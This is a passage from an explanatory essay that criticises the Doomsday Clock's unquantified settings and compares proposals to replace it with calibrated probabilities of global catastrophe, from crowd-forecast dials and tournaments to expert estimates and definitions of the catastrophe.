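# Replacing the Doomsday Clock with a Calibrated Probability of Global Catastrophe

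## What the Doomsday Clock measures and why some want a probability instead

The Doomsday Clock is a drawing of a clock face that represents how close humanity is to destroying itself with its own technology. Midnight stands for catastrophe, and the danger is greater when the minute hand is closer to it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit organisation and magazine with roots at the University of Chicago, has published the Clock since 1947. On 27 January 2026 the Bulletin set it at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. The next announcement is due in January 2027. Each setting makes headlines around the world, but the time shown doesn't correspond to a probability of any particular event. Several people have proposed a measure that would give one.

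### Who sets the Clock, and how

Scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, founded the Bulletin in 1945. When their newsletter became a magazine in June 1947, the co-editor Hyman Goldsmith asked the artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to a Manhattan Project physicist, to design a cover. She considered the symbol for uranium, then drew a clock at seven minutes to midnight. She chose the time for its appearance, not by calculation. "It looked good to my eye," she said, as quoted by the Bulletin's former director Benedict (2017) in *The Doomsday Clockwork*.

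The drawing became an indicator two years later, when the magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, moved the hand to three minutes to midnight after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Beard and Bronson (2023) write in *A Brief History of Existential Risk* that this turned a static metaphor into a dynamic one. Rabinowitch continued to set the time himself, after conversations with scientists and officials in many countries, until he died in 1973 and the Bulletin's Science and Security Board took over. According to UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, the board now has 18 members, from fields as different as nuclear science and military history. They meet twice a year, consult colleagues and a second panel that includes several Nobel laureates, and announce the result in late January.

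Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, told a UChicago News podcast in 2020 that the setting is a judgment and that no computer turns facts into a time. The members who set the Clock ask whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than a year ago, and than in all the other years the Clock was set. Then they ask which time best conveys their message.

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, the organisation gives its reasons for each move. These are the settings that matter most to the argument:

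| Year | Time to midnight | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | Langsdorf's cover design |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bombs |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Treaty ending atmospheric nuclear tests |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War, deep cuts in arsenals |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korean nuclear test, Iran, climate change |
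| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear tensions, inaction on climate |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Decay of arms control, climate, disinformation |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | War in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Failure of leaders to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Great-power rivalry, collapse of cooperation |

Midnight originally meant a nuclear exchange. According to The New York Review of Books, the board began considering climate change in 2007 and bioterrorism and artificial intelligence in 2015. The list has since grown. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the board warns of record carbon dioxide and the end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads. It also warns of "mirror" bacteria, hypothetical synthetic cells whose growth natural controls might fail to stop, and of the use of AI in pathogen design and military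 systems. The board includes autocracy too, because it sees autocracy as making the other threats harder to reverse.

As the Clock's list of threats grew, the meaning of midnight became less clear. Bronson conceded in 2020 that a clear before and after is much harder to define for climate change. She pointed to tipping points, past which recovery is very difficult, though people may not feel the effects for decades. Crossing one is a reasonable worry, but it is a different event from a nuclear exchange. The 2026 statement uses the words "catastrophe", "existential risks" and "apocalyptic dangers", but gives no death toll or date by which a reader could tell that midnight had come.

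### A setting without a quantity

Alex Barasch, writing in Slate in 2018, complained that the Bulletin neither explained its method nor tried to quantify it. In *Let's call time on the Doomsday Clock*, Ball (2023) asked where the formal methodology was and whether anyone had reviewed it.

The people behind the Clock concede much of this. Lawrence Krauss, the physicist who then chaired the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, called the number "frankly arbitrary" in *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?*, a January 2018 interview in The New Republic. He explained that a group talks at length and converges on a number. The Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin, likewise said no equation was involved in Scientific American's 2016 article *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*, but he declined to describe the procedure, citing policy.

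The secrecy is a bigger problem than the lack of an equation. Outsiders can examine expert judgment if the experts publish their individual views and disagreements. The board explains at length why it moves the hand forward or back, but publishes almost nothing about how it chooses the distance. The size of the 2020 move, 20 seconds forward, was partly a matter of emphasis. Asked about it, Bronson recalled that the members had gone back and forth, and that the change seemed more important than 10 seconds would suggest.

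Benedict responds to this line of criticism by saying that the Clock is "not a forecasting tool". The board studies events that have occurred and trends already under way, including warhead counts, carbon dioxide and sea level. She likens the Bulletin to a doctor who reads the tests, listens to the patient and the family, and then judges what could happen without treatment.

A warning can be sound without a number attached, but a diagnosis usually comes with a prognosis, and a doctor can often say how earlier patients with the same results fared. The Bulletin also keeps using the language of probability, despite disclaiming it. In its 2017 announcement it repeated its own earlier warning that "the probability of global catastrophe is very high". In 2020 it judged the international security situation "more dangerous than it has ever been", including at the height of the Cold War. In 2025 it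 warned that every second of delay "increases the probability of global disaster". These claims about likelihood could be wrong, but the Bulletin doesn't state them in a form that anyone could check.

Krauss offered a more modest defence, arguing that the direction the hand moves matters more than its absolute value, which he considered of little importance. This claim is easier to defend, because people can often agree that one year was worse than the last without agreeing on how bad either was. But in the same interview he said the two-minute setting was significant because it matched the closest the Clock had ever been to midnight, which is a claim about the absolute value.

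### Cuba in 1962 and the calm of 2007

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has long attacked warnings of doom in general. In his book *Enlightenment Now*, he called the Clock a political stunt and quoted its founder's aim "to preserve civilization by scaring men into rationality". His main evidence was that the Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight in October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, but at five minutes in the "far calmer" year of 2007.

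The National Interest's *Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock* extends the complaint to the 1960s and 1970s. The Clock ranged between seven and twelve minutes to midnight in those decades, while the world went through crises over Berlin and Cuba and the Yom Kippur War, with far more warheads than there are now.

The Clock did not move during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, possibly for practical reasons. Benedict recalls that people knew too little during the crisis about the standoff or how it would end. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Inverse that a single man set the Clock and the crisis came before he had a chance to update it. Still, the chemist Harrison Brown was alarmed enough to start a guest editorial for the Bulletin on a flight to Washington on 24 October, warning that "Midnight is upon us", according to a Guardian report excerpted in Slashdot's *Doomsday Clock Panel To Set Risk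 of Global Catastrophe*.

Rabinowitch gave a better reason. He intended the Clock to reflect basic changes in the level of continuous danger, not "the ups and downs of the international power struggle". On that reading, the two settings are consistent. After the crisis, the superpowers installed a direct communications line and signed the test-ban treaty, and the hand moved back to twelve minutes to midnight because the continuous danger had lessened.

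This is a decent answer to Pinker's example, but by the standard the Bulletin has applied more recently, the Cuban missile crisis should have counted. The board moved the hand in 2023 largely because of the war in Ukraine, and in 2026 it cited the May 2025 clash between India and Pakistan and the air strikes on Iran that June.

Lasting conditions and crises may also not be so easy to separate, because much of the danger may lie in the crises. Suppose, with invented figures, that the background risk of nuclear war is 0.2% a year, and that a crisis on the scale of Cuba occurs once in 25 years and carries a 10% chance of war. Crises then add about 0.4 percentage points to the average annual risk, twice as much as the background. A forecaster might have put the risk at roughly 0.6% for the year ahead in January 1962, and at 10% for the next fortnight on 24 October. These estimates would be consistent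 because each is for a stated period. A Clock setting of seven minutes to midnight has no stated period, so Pinker and Rabinowitch can read it differently and neither can show that the other is mistaken.

### Unlike dangers on one dial

The philosopher Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told Live Science in 2016 that combining different threats had made the Clock's meaning less clear, and that it was perhaps easier to interpret when it covered only nuclear war. He said the Clock was not really a numerical estimate and that its publishers did not explain how they accounted for future risks such as AI.

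One problem is that the Clock combines threats with very different timescales. Scientific American's writer pointed out that a nuclear war could do its damage within hours, while Greenland's ice would take a century or more to melt even in the worst case, so one minute on the Clock might represent anything from a day to a hundred years. Wellerstein (2023), in *Nuclear threats?*, observed that a nuclear crisis can escalate within a week and ease substantially within a year, while climate change develops gradually and has no quick solution. He suggested that climate might need its own symbol.

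A single hand also hides offsetting changes. In January 2016, after a nuclear agreement with Iran and a climate agreement in Paris, the board left the hand at three minutes to midnight, citing among other things the modernisation of arsenals and hostility between the great powers. Anyone who saw only the hand could not tell a year in which little happened from a year in which large changes cancelled out. The board discusses each hazard separately in its written statements, which helps, but it doesn't quantify them.

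Benedict resists saying which threat is greater. She compares the question to standing in a burning house and arguing over whether smoke or a falling timber is the worse way to die. Her underlying point is that the dangers interact. More nuclear power, for example, would cut emissions but could spread bomb material, and shortages caused by warming could lead to war. Any estimate of the total risk has to allow for these interactions. Her analogy is less persuasive as a reason not to compare the threats at all, because a government with money for either pathogen surveillance or safer missile command has to choose between them.

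### Running out of dial

Langsdorf drew the hand close to midnight and, according to National Geographic's *The atomic scientists' Doomsday Clock is now 75*, apparently never considered that editors might want to set it more than 15 minutes before midnight. They have done so once, in 1991, when they set it at 17 minutes. Ball compares the clock to a scale from 1 to 100 that never drops below 99. He is about right if the dial represents a whole day, since 17 minutes is 1.2% of 24 hours and 85 seconds is 0.1%.

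The clock has even less room near midnight. In 2016, a Scientific American writer wondered whether the board would have to start moving the hand by seconds, and in 2020 it did. The hand moved seven minutes in 1991 but only one second in 2025, and the board asked the public to treat that second as a sign of extreme danger. Krauss had predicted smaller steps, reasoning that people want some "real estate" left before doomsday. If so, the size of a step depends on how much space remains as well as on how much the world has changed, and the board publishes no scale for converting changes in the world into movements of the hand.

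Even supporters of the Clock worry about this. "What does it mean to go from 89 seconds to 75 seconds?" asked Joseph Cirincione, a veteran of nuclear policy, in 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026). A probability has more room to show rising risk, since an annual risk of 1% can double six times and reach only 64%.

### The defence from purpose

Cirincione would still keep the Clock because no other symbol has drawn nearly as much public attention. Alexandra Bell, who now heads the Bulletin, asked in the same article whether a bare statement from a group of scientists would reach as many people. Krauss similarly argued in 2018 that the Clock exists to alert the public to dangers it seldom considers, and that scientists may use emotional tools to do that. They seem right about the Clock's reach, but whether frightened people then do anything useful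 is a separate question.

Critics have also accused the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists of pushing a political agenda. Benedict answered in 2017 that it had moved the hand away from midnight almost as often as toward it, and as often under Republican presidents as under Democratic ones. Her first claim is generous, since by then the hand had moved toward midnight fourteen times and away from it eight times. All five moves since, which bring the Bulletin's count to 27, have been toward midnight. Her second claim is better supported, since six of the eight moves away from midnight came under Republican presidents.

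If the Clock's board chooses the time that best conveys its message, a sceptical reader will discount the setting by however much he thinks the board exaggerates, and he cannot learn whether his discount is too large. An official deciding how much to spend on prevention needs to know how likely the disaster is and by when, which the Clock was never designed to show.

### What a probability would add

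A subjective probability is a number for how strongly a person believes that something will happen. A commuter who gives her train a 20% chance of being late should consider $20 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it is late. Another passenger, who has heard about a broken signal, may reasonably say 60%. Both numbers are opinions, not measurements like a thermometer reading, which partly answers Scientific American's verdict that nobody can measure catastrophic threats meaningfully. But they are definite enough for others to compare with what happens.

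Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match what happens. If a forecaster gives each of 200 events a 10% chance and about 20 occur, her forecasts are well calibrated. If 60 occur, her forecasts were too low. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single outcome provides very little evidence about it.

A base rate is how often a given kind of event has happened in the past. A volcano that has erupted 12 times in 600 years has a base rate of 2% a year. That is a sensible starting estimate for a forecaster who knows nothing else about the volcano, but the estimate should be higher if the ground has begun to swell.

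The base rate for the worst catastrophes is hard to estimate because none has happened. Beard and Bronson cite a 2013 study that put the odds of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2011 at 61%, and add that we may never know what the chances really were. Spread evenly over the 66 years, 61% comes to about 1.4% a year. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for the whole period would be 39% at that rate and 94% at 0.1% a year. The absence of a nuclear war therefore favours the lower rate, but only by a factor of about 2.4, which is weak evidence for choosing between estimates that differ fourteenfold. This weakens both Ball's taunt that the Bulletin has been crying doom for more than 70 years and any claim that survival has been pure luck.

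Anyone building a replacement would first have to define the event, because "catastrophe" alone is too vague. A definition such as "a disaster that begins in 2027 and kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years" would let people with very different views agree afterwards on whether the event had occurred.

The publisher would then have to give reasons for each change in the number. For example, if it raised its annual probability from 0.50% to 0.55% because New START expired on 5 February 2026, it would have to explain which route to war had become more likely and what later news would lead it to lower the figure again.

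The hardest part of publishing a probability of catastrophe is checking it. If the publisher announces 0.5% and no catastrophe occurs that year, the outcome is consistent with 0.5%, but also with 0.05% and 5%. Outsiders can still check whether the same forecasters do well on smaller and more frequent events, and whether they revise their figures when the news they named in advance arrives. A large part of the case for replacing the Clock depends on how much good results on these checks indicate about a forecast of catastrophe, which is uncertain.

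## Compare the proposals made so far

Some people who wanted to replace the clock with odds had no method for producing them. In *Putting Odds on the Human Future*, the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf (2017) asked why people should settle for a "warning buzzer" when they could use Bayesian statistics and climate simulations to estimate the chances of various futures, including good ones. He admitted that he had only a joke chart to offer so far.

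*Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks* presents a more developed scale, with six colours from white to purple, that resembles the Torino scale astronomers use for asteroids. Each colour covers a range of probabilities over the next century. The paper puts artificial intelligence at red, full-scale nuclear war and synthetic biology at orange, global warming and natural pandemics at yellow, and asteroids at green. The scale shows each hazard separately, which the Clock's single hand can't do. But a risk can grow a good deal without changing colour, and the placements were the authors' own estimates.

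### A crowd's forecast on a clock face

Metaculus is a website where members post probabilities for future events and can revise them at any time. *The Metaculus Doomsday Clock* uses the site's median forecast (half are higher and half are lower) of the probability that humanity will be extinct by 2100. The clock's hand starts at midnight and moves forward 14.4 minutes, a hundredth of 24 hours, for each percentage point. There are 24 hours left at 0%, and the hand reaches midnight again at 100%.

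The proposed clock divides 24 hours into 100 parts of 14.4 minutes, one for each percentage point of probability. The forecasts come from jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017), which had about 1,800 forecasters and a median of 1% in autumn 2025. That median puts the hand at about 12:14 a.m., with almost 23 hours and 46 minutes left until the next midnight. The median has also been 0.3%, which would leave about 23 hours and 56 minutes.

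The same rule gives absurd results for the Bulletin's settings. Its 2026 setting of 85 seconds to midnight would mean a 99.9% chance of extinction, and even its 1991 setting of 17 minutes would mean 98.8%. The Bulletin never proposed this conversion, so the results aren't a fair criticism of it, but readers could easily confuse the two clocks. On an ordinary twelve-hour face, a 0.3% forecast appears just after twelve and the Bulletin's current setting just before, so someone who glanced at both might think they agreed.

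The Metaculus version fixes the Clock's worst defect, since anyone can look up the question and work out where the hand should be. Most of its remaining problems concern the number it uses. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 33% chance that the world's population will fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. If the clock used that question instead, the hand would jump to 7:55 in the morning without any change in the world.

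The hand also doesn't show how much the forecasters disagree. At an earlier date, when 1,285 people had answered the extinction question, Metaculus showed a range of 0.1% to 8% around the 1%. On the dial, that range runs from a minute and a half past midnight to almost two o'clock.

Because the end date is fixed, the hand should also drift back over time even if the yearly danger stays the same. If that danger adds up to 1% between now and 2100, the forecast should fall to about 0.5% halfway through, and the hand should move back seven minutes. A rolling period, such as the next hundred years, would avoid this. The clock's maker invited improvements and also warned that forecasters have a reason to report a lower probability than they believe, because nobody can penalise them after humanity is gone.

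### The same forecasts as a tree

The X-Risk Tree website also takes its numbers from Metaculus but shows a tree instead of a clock. Its developer, who had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, found a countdown fatalistic because midnight still looms even after the clock is turned back. People can prune a tree's branches, and he hoped the image would reach those who worry about catastrophe and feel unable to do anything about it.

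The data come from the Ragnarok series, a set of Metaculus questions about sudden falls in population. Each branch represents near extinction, a lesser catastrophe or survival, and the forecasts determine how many branches each outcome gets. Viewers can see that catastrophes vary in severity and that many branches avoid them, which a clock hand can't show.

The data can't fully support the name. Near extinction here means that at least 95% of people die, which could leave about 400 million alive. The chance of that is an upper limit on the chance of extinction, but not on the chance of existential catastrophe, because humanity could lose its prospects for good without great loss of life, for instance under a permanent worldwide tyranny. The developer was also dissatisfied with the name and offered $100 for a better one.

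Using borrowed data also made the tree depend on which forecast the developer fetched. At one time, the community forecast for the Ragnarok series implied a 12% chance of near extinction by 2100, while Metaculus's own forecast, which gave more weight to members with good records, implied less than 4%. The first figure would give the tree three times as many dead branches as the second.

### Asking governments to run it

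A display that relies on volunteers' forecasts is limited to the questions volunteers find interesting. Christian Ruhl (2022), in *How Policymakers Can Build a Better Doomsday Clock*, wanted governments to take up crowd forecasting themselves. He wrote for the website Lawfare three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when many people were asking how likely a nuclear war was and the Clock showed only that the risk was too high. His "new kind of Doomsday Clock" is closer to a forecasting service than to a dial. Many people would estimate the chances of events such as escalation in Ukraine or another pandemic, a platform would combine their estimates and score their accuracy, and officials would get early warnings.

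His main evidence came from tournaments organised by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community. In them, trained teams of forecasters, many with no special knowledge of the subject, beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information. He also credited Cosmic Bazaar, a British government platform, with drawing senior officials' attention to a growing terrorist threat in Mozambique that they might otherwise have missed.

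Ruhl acknowledged that forecasting works best on narrow questions that a clear rule will settle fairly soon, while a clock needs answers to broad questions about the distant future. Forecasts of events several years away are less accurate, and unprecedented events may have no base rate. Officials also struggle to interpret a number given without explanation. He thought even small improvements in near-term warning would be worthwhile. That seems right, but a government could make them without publishing a probability of catastrophe.

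The platforms he named have had mixed success. Cosmic Bazaar opened in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) described civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging on each morning to forecast events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by a given date. According to its American counterpart, INFER (2023), Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters by February 2023, and the two platforms had begun asking their forecasters identical questions about science and technology.

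INFER started at Georgetown University as Foretell, moved to the University of Maryland in 2022, and then went to the research organisation RAND, which renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RAND, 2024). In May 2025, RAND still hoped to make it the world's leading crowd-forecasting operation on policy questions (RAND, 2025). RAND has since shut the platform, leaving a read-only archive of 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people, with 298 of its 409 questions scored.

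Ruhl's third example was a tool for American analysts that Morgan Muir, a deputy director of national intelligence, had announced in 2021. It doesn't seem to have become established. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists memo for the administration that took office in January 2025, urged the intelligence director's office to "resume" its work on crowd forecasting. The memo said that earlier attempts to bring probabilities into intelligence analysis had failed, largely because of internal politics, and suggested RAND's platform as one possible host for the next attempt.

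The American platform closed after seven seasons under three hosts, while the Bulletin has kept its Clock going since 1947. A replacement for the Clock that forecasts risk to 2100 needs an institution that will still be updating the forecast in 2050, and a government programme that depends on the interest of a few senior officials is unlikely to last that long. The closure matters for this reason, though it isn't evidence that the platform's forecasts were bad.

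### A second generation of tournaments

Ruhl put much of his hope in a plan published two months before his article, in Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). He disclosed that members of Founders Pledge, the charity where he works, paid for the research. Philip Tetlock is the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* argues that the forecasting tournaments of that era, which score people on short-range events, aren't suited to existential risk. It says organisers should also reward people for asking good questions, for explanations that make others more accurate, and for sound policy advice.

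They list ten challenges:

1. Balance rigour with relevance, since the questions that matter most may take decades to settle.
2. Find questions whose answers would change minds about the distant outcome.
3. Get explanations as well as numbers.
4. Turn forecasts into advice that officials can act on now.
5. Recruit the right mix of generalists and specialists.
6. Keep them motivated over the long haul.
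7. Choose ways to ask about, and to score, very small probabilities.
8. Train participants for unfamiliar kinds of reasoning, partly in simulated worlds.
9. Compare the results with outside benchmarks such as prediction markets.
10. Screen out questions that would help people who want to do harm.

The proposal relies heavily on two tools. Conditional trees link a distant catastrophe to earlier events that forecasters can check, and reciprocal scoring grades each team on how well it predicts another skilled team's answers. The final product is a ranking of policies by how much risk each removes per dollar, with the forecasts and explanations behind it. An official deciding between pathogen surveillance and safer missile command would find that ranking much more useful than a single number for all catastrophes together.

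Karger and colleagues also want to keep forecasting separate from advocacy. They say that if officials ignore any risk below 1%, researchers should educate the officials rather than change the forecasts. The Bulletin's board has never separated the two in this way; it asks what time best conveys its message.

To show what the plan might be worth, they imagine a 10% chance that a biological disaster wipes out humanity by 2100. An ordinary trusted adviser picks a policy that cuts the risk to 8%, a reduction of two percentage points. They then suppose that each part of their method multiplies this reduction: by 1.2 for having teams judge policies, 1.25 for better explanations, 1.1 for better questions and 1.3 for better forecasts. Together, these increase the reduction to about 4.3 points, so the risk falls to 5.7%. If a billion lives are at stake, the extra 2.3 points would save 23 million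 lives in expectation.

They call these effect sizes "guesswork". The most important guess, and the easiest to overlook, is the adviser's two-point reduction, because the whole calculation scales with it. It is generous to suppose that one recommendation would remove a fifth of the danger. If it removed a hundredth of that, the method would add only 0.023 points to the reduction, and the expected saving would shrink to 230,000 lives. That may still be a bargain for the price of a tournament. They also point out that the multipliers could fall below one. If badly chosen questions made the advice 30% less useful instead of 10% more useful, the risk would end at about 7.3%, and the method would lose most of its advantage over the ordinary adviser.

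### What is running now

Sentinel, a small nonprofit that tries to spot large catastrophes early, comes closest to a working instrument. Each week its software scans millions of news items, language models filter them, and a team of forecasters discusses what remains and assigns probabilities.

The baseline for the weekly work comes from seven forecasters at Samotsvety (2024), a group with a strong record in forecasting competitions. They estimated the chance that each of several hazards would directly kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. They used the best model where one existed and mostly pooled their own judgments elsewhere. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, far short of the tenth of humanity that definitions of global catastrophe often require. Events of this size have happened recently, so forecasters can start from a base rate. COVID-19, for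 example, killed more than a million people in 2020 and again in 2021. But even a good estimate for a million deaths leaves the chance of a billion deaths largely uncertain.

Sempere (2026) opened the 20 April issue of *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* with nine probabilities, each with the spread of the forecasters' answers. The forecasters gave a 14% chance (5% to 25%) that a cyberattack or campaign would do more than $15 billion of damage within a year, a 20% chance (5% to 40%) that the United States and Iran would still be fighting on 3 November, and a 41% chance that the Democrats would take the Senate in the midterm elections. Outsiders could judge the team's accuracy from the outcomes of a few hundred such questions, though a single outcome would be almost no evidence.

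The spread of individual forecasts is worth publishing alongside the combined figure. Together, the forecasters put the chance of an American civil war by 2030 at 1.6%, or 2% if enough states agreed to elect the president by national popular vote. One forecaster's estimate rose from 2.5% to 7% under that condition, but a reader who saw only the combined figures would not know that anyone on the team thought the agreement was dangerous.

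None of the nine was a probability of global catastrophe. The closest thing to an overall verdict was a coloured dot in the headline, which was yellow that week. Sentinel has used green to mean that it sees no signs of a global catastrophe in the short term. The dot is clearer than "85 seconds" and can change within days, which would have been useful during the Cuban missile crisis. But it contains no probability, so a government can't use it to decide how much to spend. The organisation is also fragile, and lists money, staff and distribution as its bottlenecks.

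Metaculus combines many small questions into one figure in a different way. *Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025) explains that the creator of an index picks an important but vague subject, chooses questions that bear on it, and gives each a weight and a direction. The site then combines the current forecasts into a number between -100 and 100. For an index of readiness for artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people), workshop participants imagined that such a system would arrive in 2030 and wrote down three things they would ask an oracle about the world just before then. They debated the candidates, and then each distributed ten points. Eight questions made the final list, with laws on safety policies, audits and transparency tied for first place with a public list of AI incidents.

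The index is a weighted average of forecast scores. In an invented example, a forecast scores 100 if the good outcome is certain and -100 if the bad outcome is certain. A 60% chance of a helpful law then scores 20, and a 30% chance of a harmful event scores 40, because the good outcome has a 70% chance. If the law has three times the weight of the event, the index is 25.

But an index value of 25 isn't a probability, and neither is a Clock setting. Unlike the Clock, an index has a method that critics can inspect and attack, as Hickman hopes they will. Its author doesn't have to derive the weights from evidence, though, and she allows that they may be completely "vibes-based". An index might work well for showing the public which way things are moving, but it can't replace a probability. So far nobody has built one on the Clock's subject. The three that Metaculus listed in 2026 cover the spread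 of AI through society, readiness for artificial general intelligence and threats to democracy in the United States.

### A number from the chair of the board

The least expected figure comes from Daniel Holz, a University of Chicago physicist who chairs the Bulletin's Science and Security Board, which sets the Clock. In February 2026, soon after the board moved the hand to 85 seconds to midnight, the podcaster Liron Shapira asked him for his probability of doom.

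Holz began by defining his terms, which the Clock does not do. He took doom to mean the end of civilisation from any cause within a period "on the order of a century". Some people might survive, but without electricity, phones or functioning governments. He said he had in mind a distribution, not a single number, and put its peak at 30 or 40%, perhaps as high as 50%. He would be shocked if the true figure were below 20%, but he didn't think it was 99%.

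Holz's 30 to 50% is equivalent to a constant risk of 0.36% to 0.69% a year over a hundred years. On the Metaculus dial, the same range would put the hand between 7:12 in the morning and noon, whereas the board he chairs had put it a minute and a half before midnight. Holz helped choose 85 seconds and believes the danger has never been greater, yet he thinks civilisation has at least an even chance of getting through the century. He said his own view was distinct from the board's, but the contrast should still rule out reading the Clock as a linear scale of risk.

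His figure is also far above the 1% on Metaculus, partly because the Metaculus figure is for extinction, and a collapse that leaves survivors is much more likely. Metaculus forecasters gave a 33% chance to a 10% fall in population, which looks closer to his range. But that fall would be a milder event than the one Holz described, so he is probably still more pessimistic than they are.

Shapira suggested that the board work out a probability first, keep the Clock for publicity, and publish a table translating one into the other. Holz said he loved the idea and was working on his own equation.

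A table would need more than Holz's one figure, because many tables fit it. If 85 seconds means 40%, one rule might make the odds of catastrophe inversely proportional to the time remaining. The 1991 setting of 17 minutes is twelve times as long, so the odds would be a twelfth as large and the probability about 5%. Another rule might subtract five percentage points each time the distance from midnight doubles, which gives about 22% for 1991. Both rules fit Holz's figure for 2026, but their results for 1991 differ by a factor of four. Holz and his colleagues could find out whether they share a scale by each writing down a figure for 1991 as well.

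Even a good table would only describe what past settings meant. If the board kept choosing the time by discussion and looked up the probability afterwards, the table would make the choice look precise without making it better founded. Shapira would have the board start with the probability, which avoids this problem but requires the board to settle the questions on which the proposals below differ.

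| Proposal | Event | Period | Whose judgment | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks* | Each hazard separately | Next century | The authors | Six colours |
| *The Metaculus Doomsday Clock* | Extinction | To 2100 | Open crowd | Time on a 24-hour dial |
| X-Risk Tree | Population falls of 10% and 95% | To 2100 | Open crowd | Branches |
| Ruhl | Crises and their early signs | Mostly near term | Crowds run by governments | Probabilities for officials |
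| Karger and colleagues | Existential risks and events leading to them | One year to several decades | Selected generalists and specialists | Forecasts, explanations, ranked policies |
| Sentinel | Warning signs of large catastrophes | Mostly weeks to a few years | Small expert team | Weekly probabilities and a colour |
| Hickman | A broad theme | Set by each index | Index author for weights, crowd for forecasts | Score from -100 to 100 |
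| Holz, to Shapira | End of civilisation | About a century | One expert | A range, 30 to 50% |

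## Define the catastrophe and the period

People who give very different chances of doom are often talking about different events. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) listed several public figures' "p(doom)", their guesses at the probability that AI causes some kind of doomsday. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, said 99.99%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave 10 to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. Some people use the term to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, so the numbers alone don't show how far these people disagree.

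Similar probabilities can also imply very different annual risks if they cover different periods. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set this beside an estimate of 10 to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, but gave no period for his estimate. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1.05% a year. If Hinton meant the period to 2100, the low end of his range is about 0.14% a year, roughly a seventh as much.

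A clear definition can show what people disagree about, even though it won't make everyone agree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. After eight weeks, the worried group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Both groups answered the same question, so its wording can't explain the gap.

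The researchers then asked about a wider set of harms from AI over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being. This time the medians were 40% and 30%. The groups also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, giving dates of 2045 and 2450. Much of the dispute was apparently about when AI would do great harm, but the wider question changed both the event and the period, so we can't tell how much each change mattered.

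### Four candidate events

Extinction is the easiest of the candidate catastrophes to define and, on most views, the worst. It is also the least likely, and nobody would be left to record it. Forecasters can use a stand-in, such as a population below 5,000, but few people would be able to check that either.

A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, about 830 million people, is more likely than extinction, and survivors could count the dead. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about both events in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 9% chance of a catastrophe. The median domain expert, a specialist in one of the hazards, gave 6% and 20%. The superforecasters' median was nine times higher for catastrophe than for extinction, a larger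 ratio than the one between the two groups on either event.

The drawback of this definition is that humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future will see such a loss as a warning sign of something worse, but it is still a catastrophe for anyone who cares about the people alive now.

A good definition counts excess deaths, meaning those above the number expected without the disaster. Tamay's (2018) Metaculus question, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, was instead about a net fall in population within five years. The world's population grows by about 70 million a year, or roughly 4% over five years. If births carried on as usual, a disaster that killed exactly a tenth of humanity would leave the population only about 6% smaller, and the answer would be no. Counting all deaths would overstate the disaster's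 effect, because nearly 4% of people die in any five years anyway.

Holz had the end of civilisation in mind when he gave Shapira his estimate, and that is probably closer to what most people think midnight represents. But if it means the loss of functioning governments, a forecaster needs to know how many must fail and for how long. A rule could require, for example, that world electricity output fall by 90% and stay that low for five years. Any observers who still had the instruments and records could check this, though people would argue over whether electricity was the right measure.

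### The trouble with "existential catastrophe"

An existential catastrophe is usually defined as extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) explains why people want a term broader than extinction. Nuclear war might leave survivors who never rebuild an advanced civilisation. A worldwide tyranny might last forever and make most future lives miserable, or climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support.

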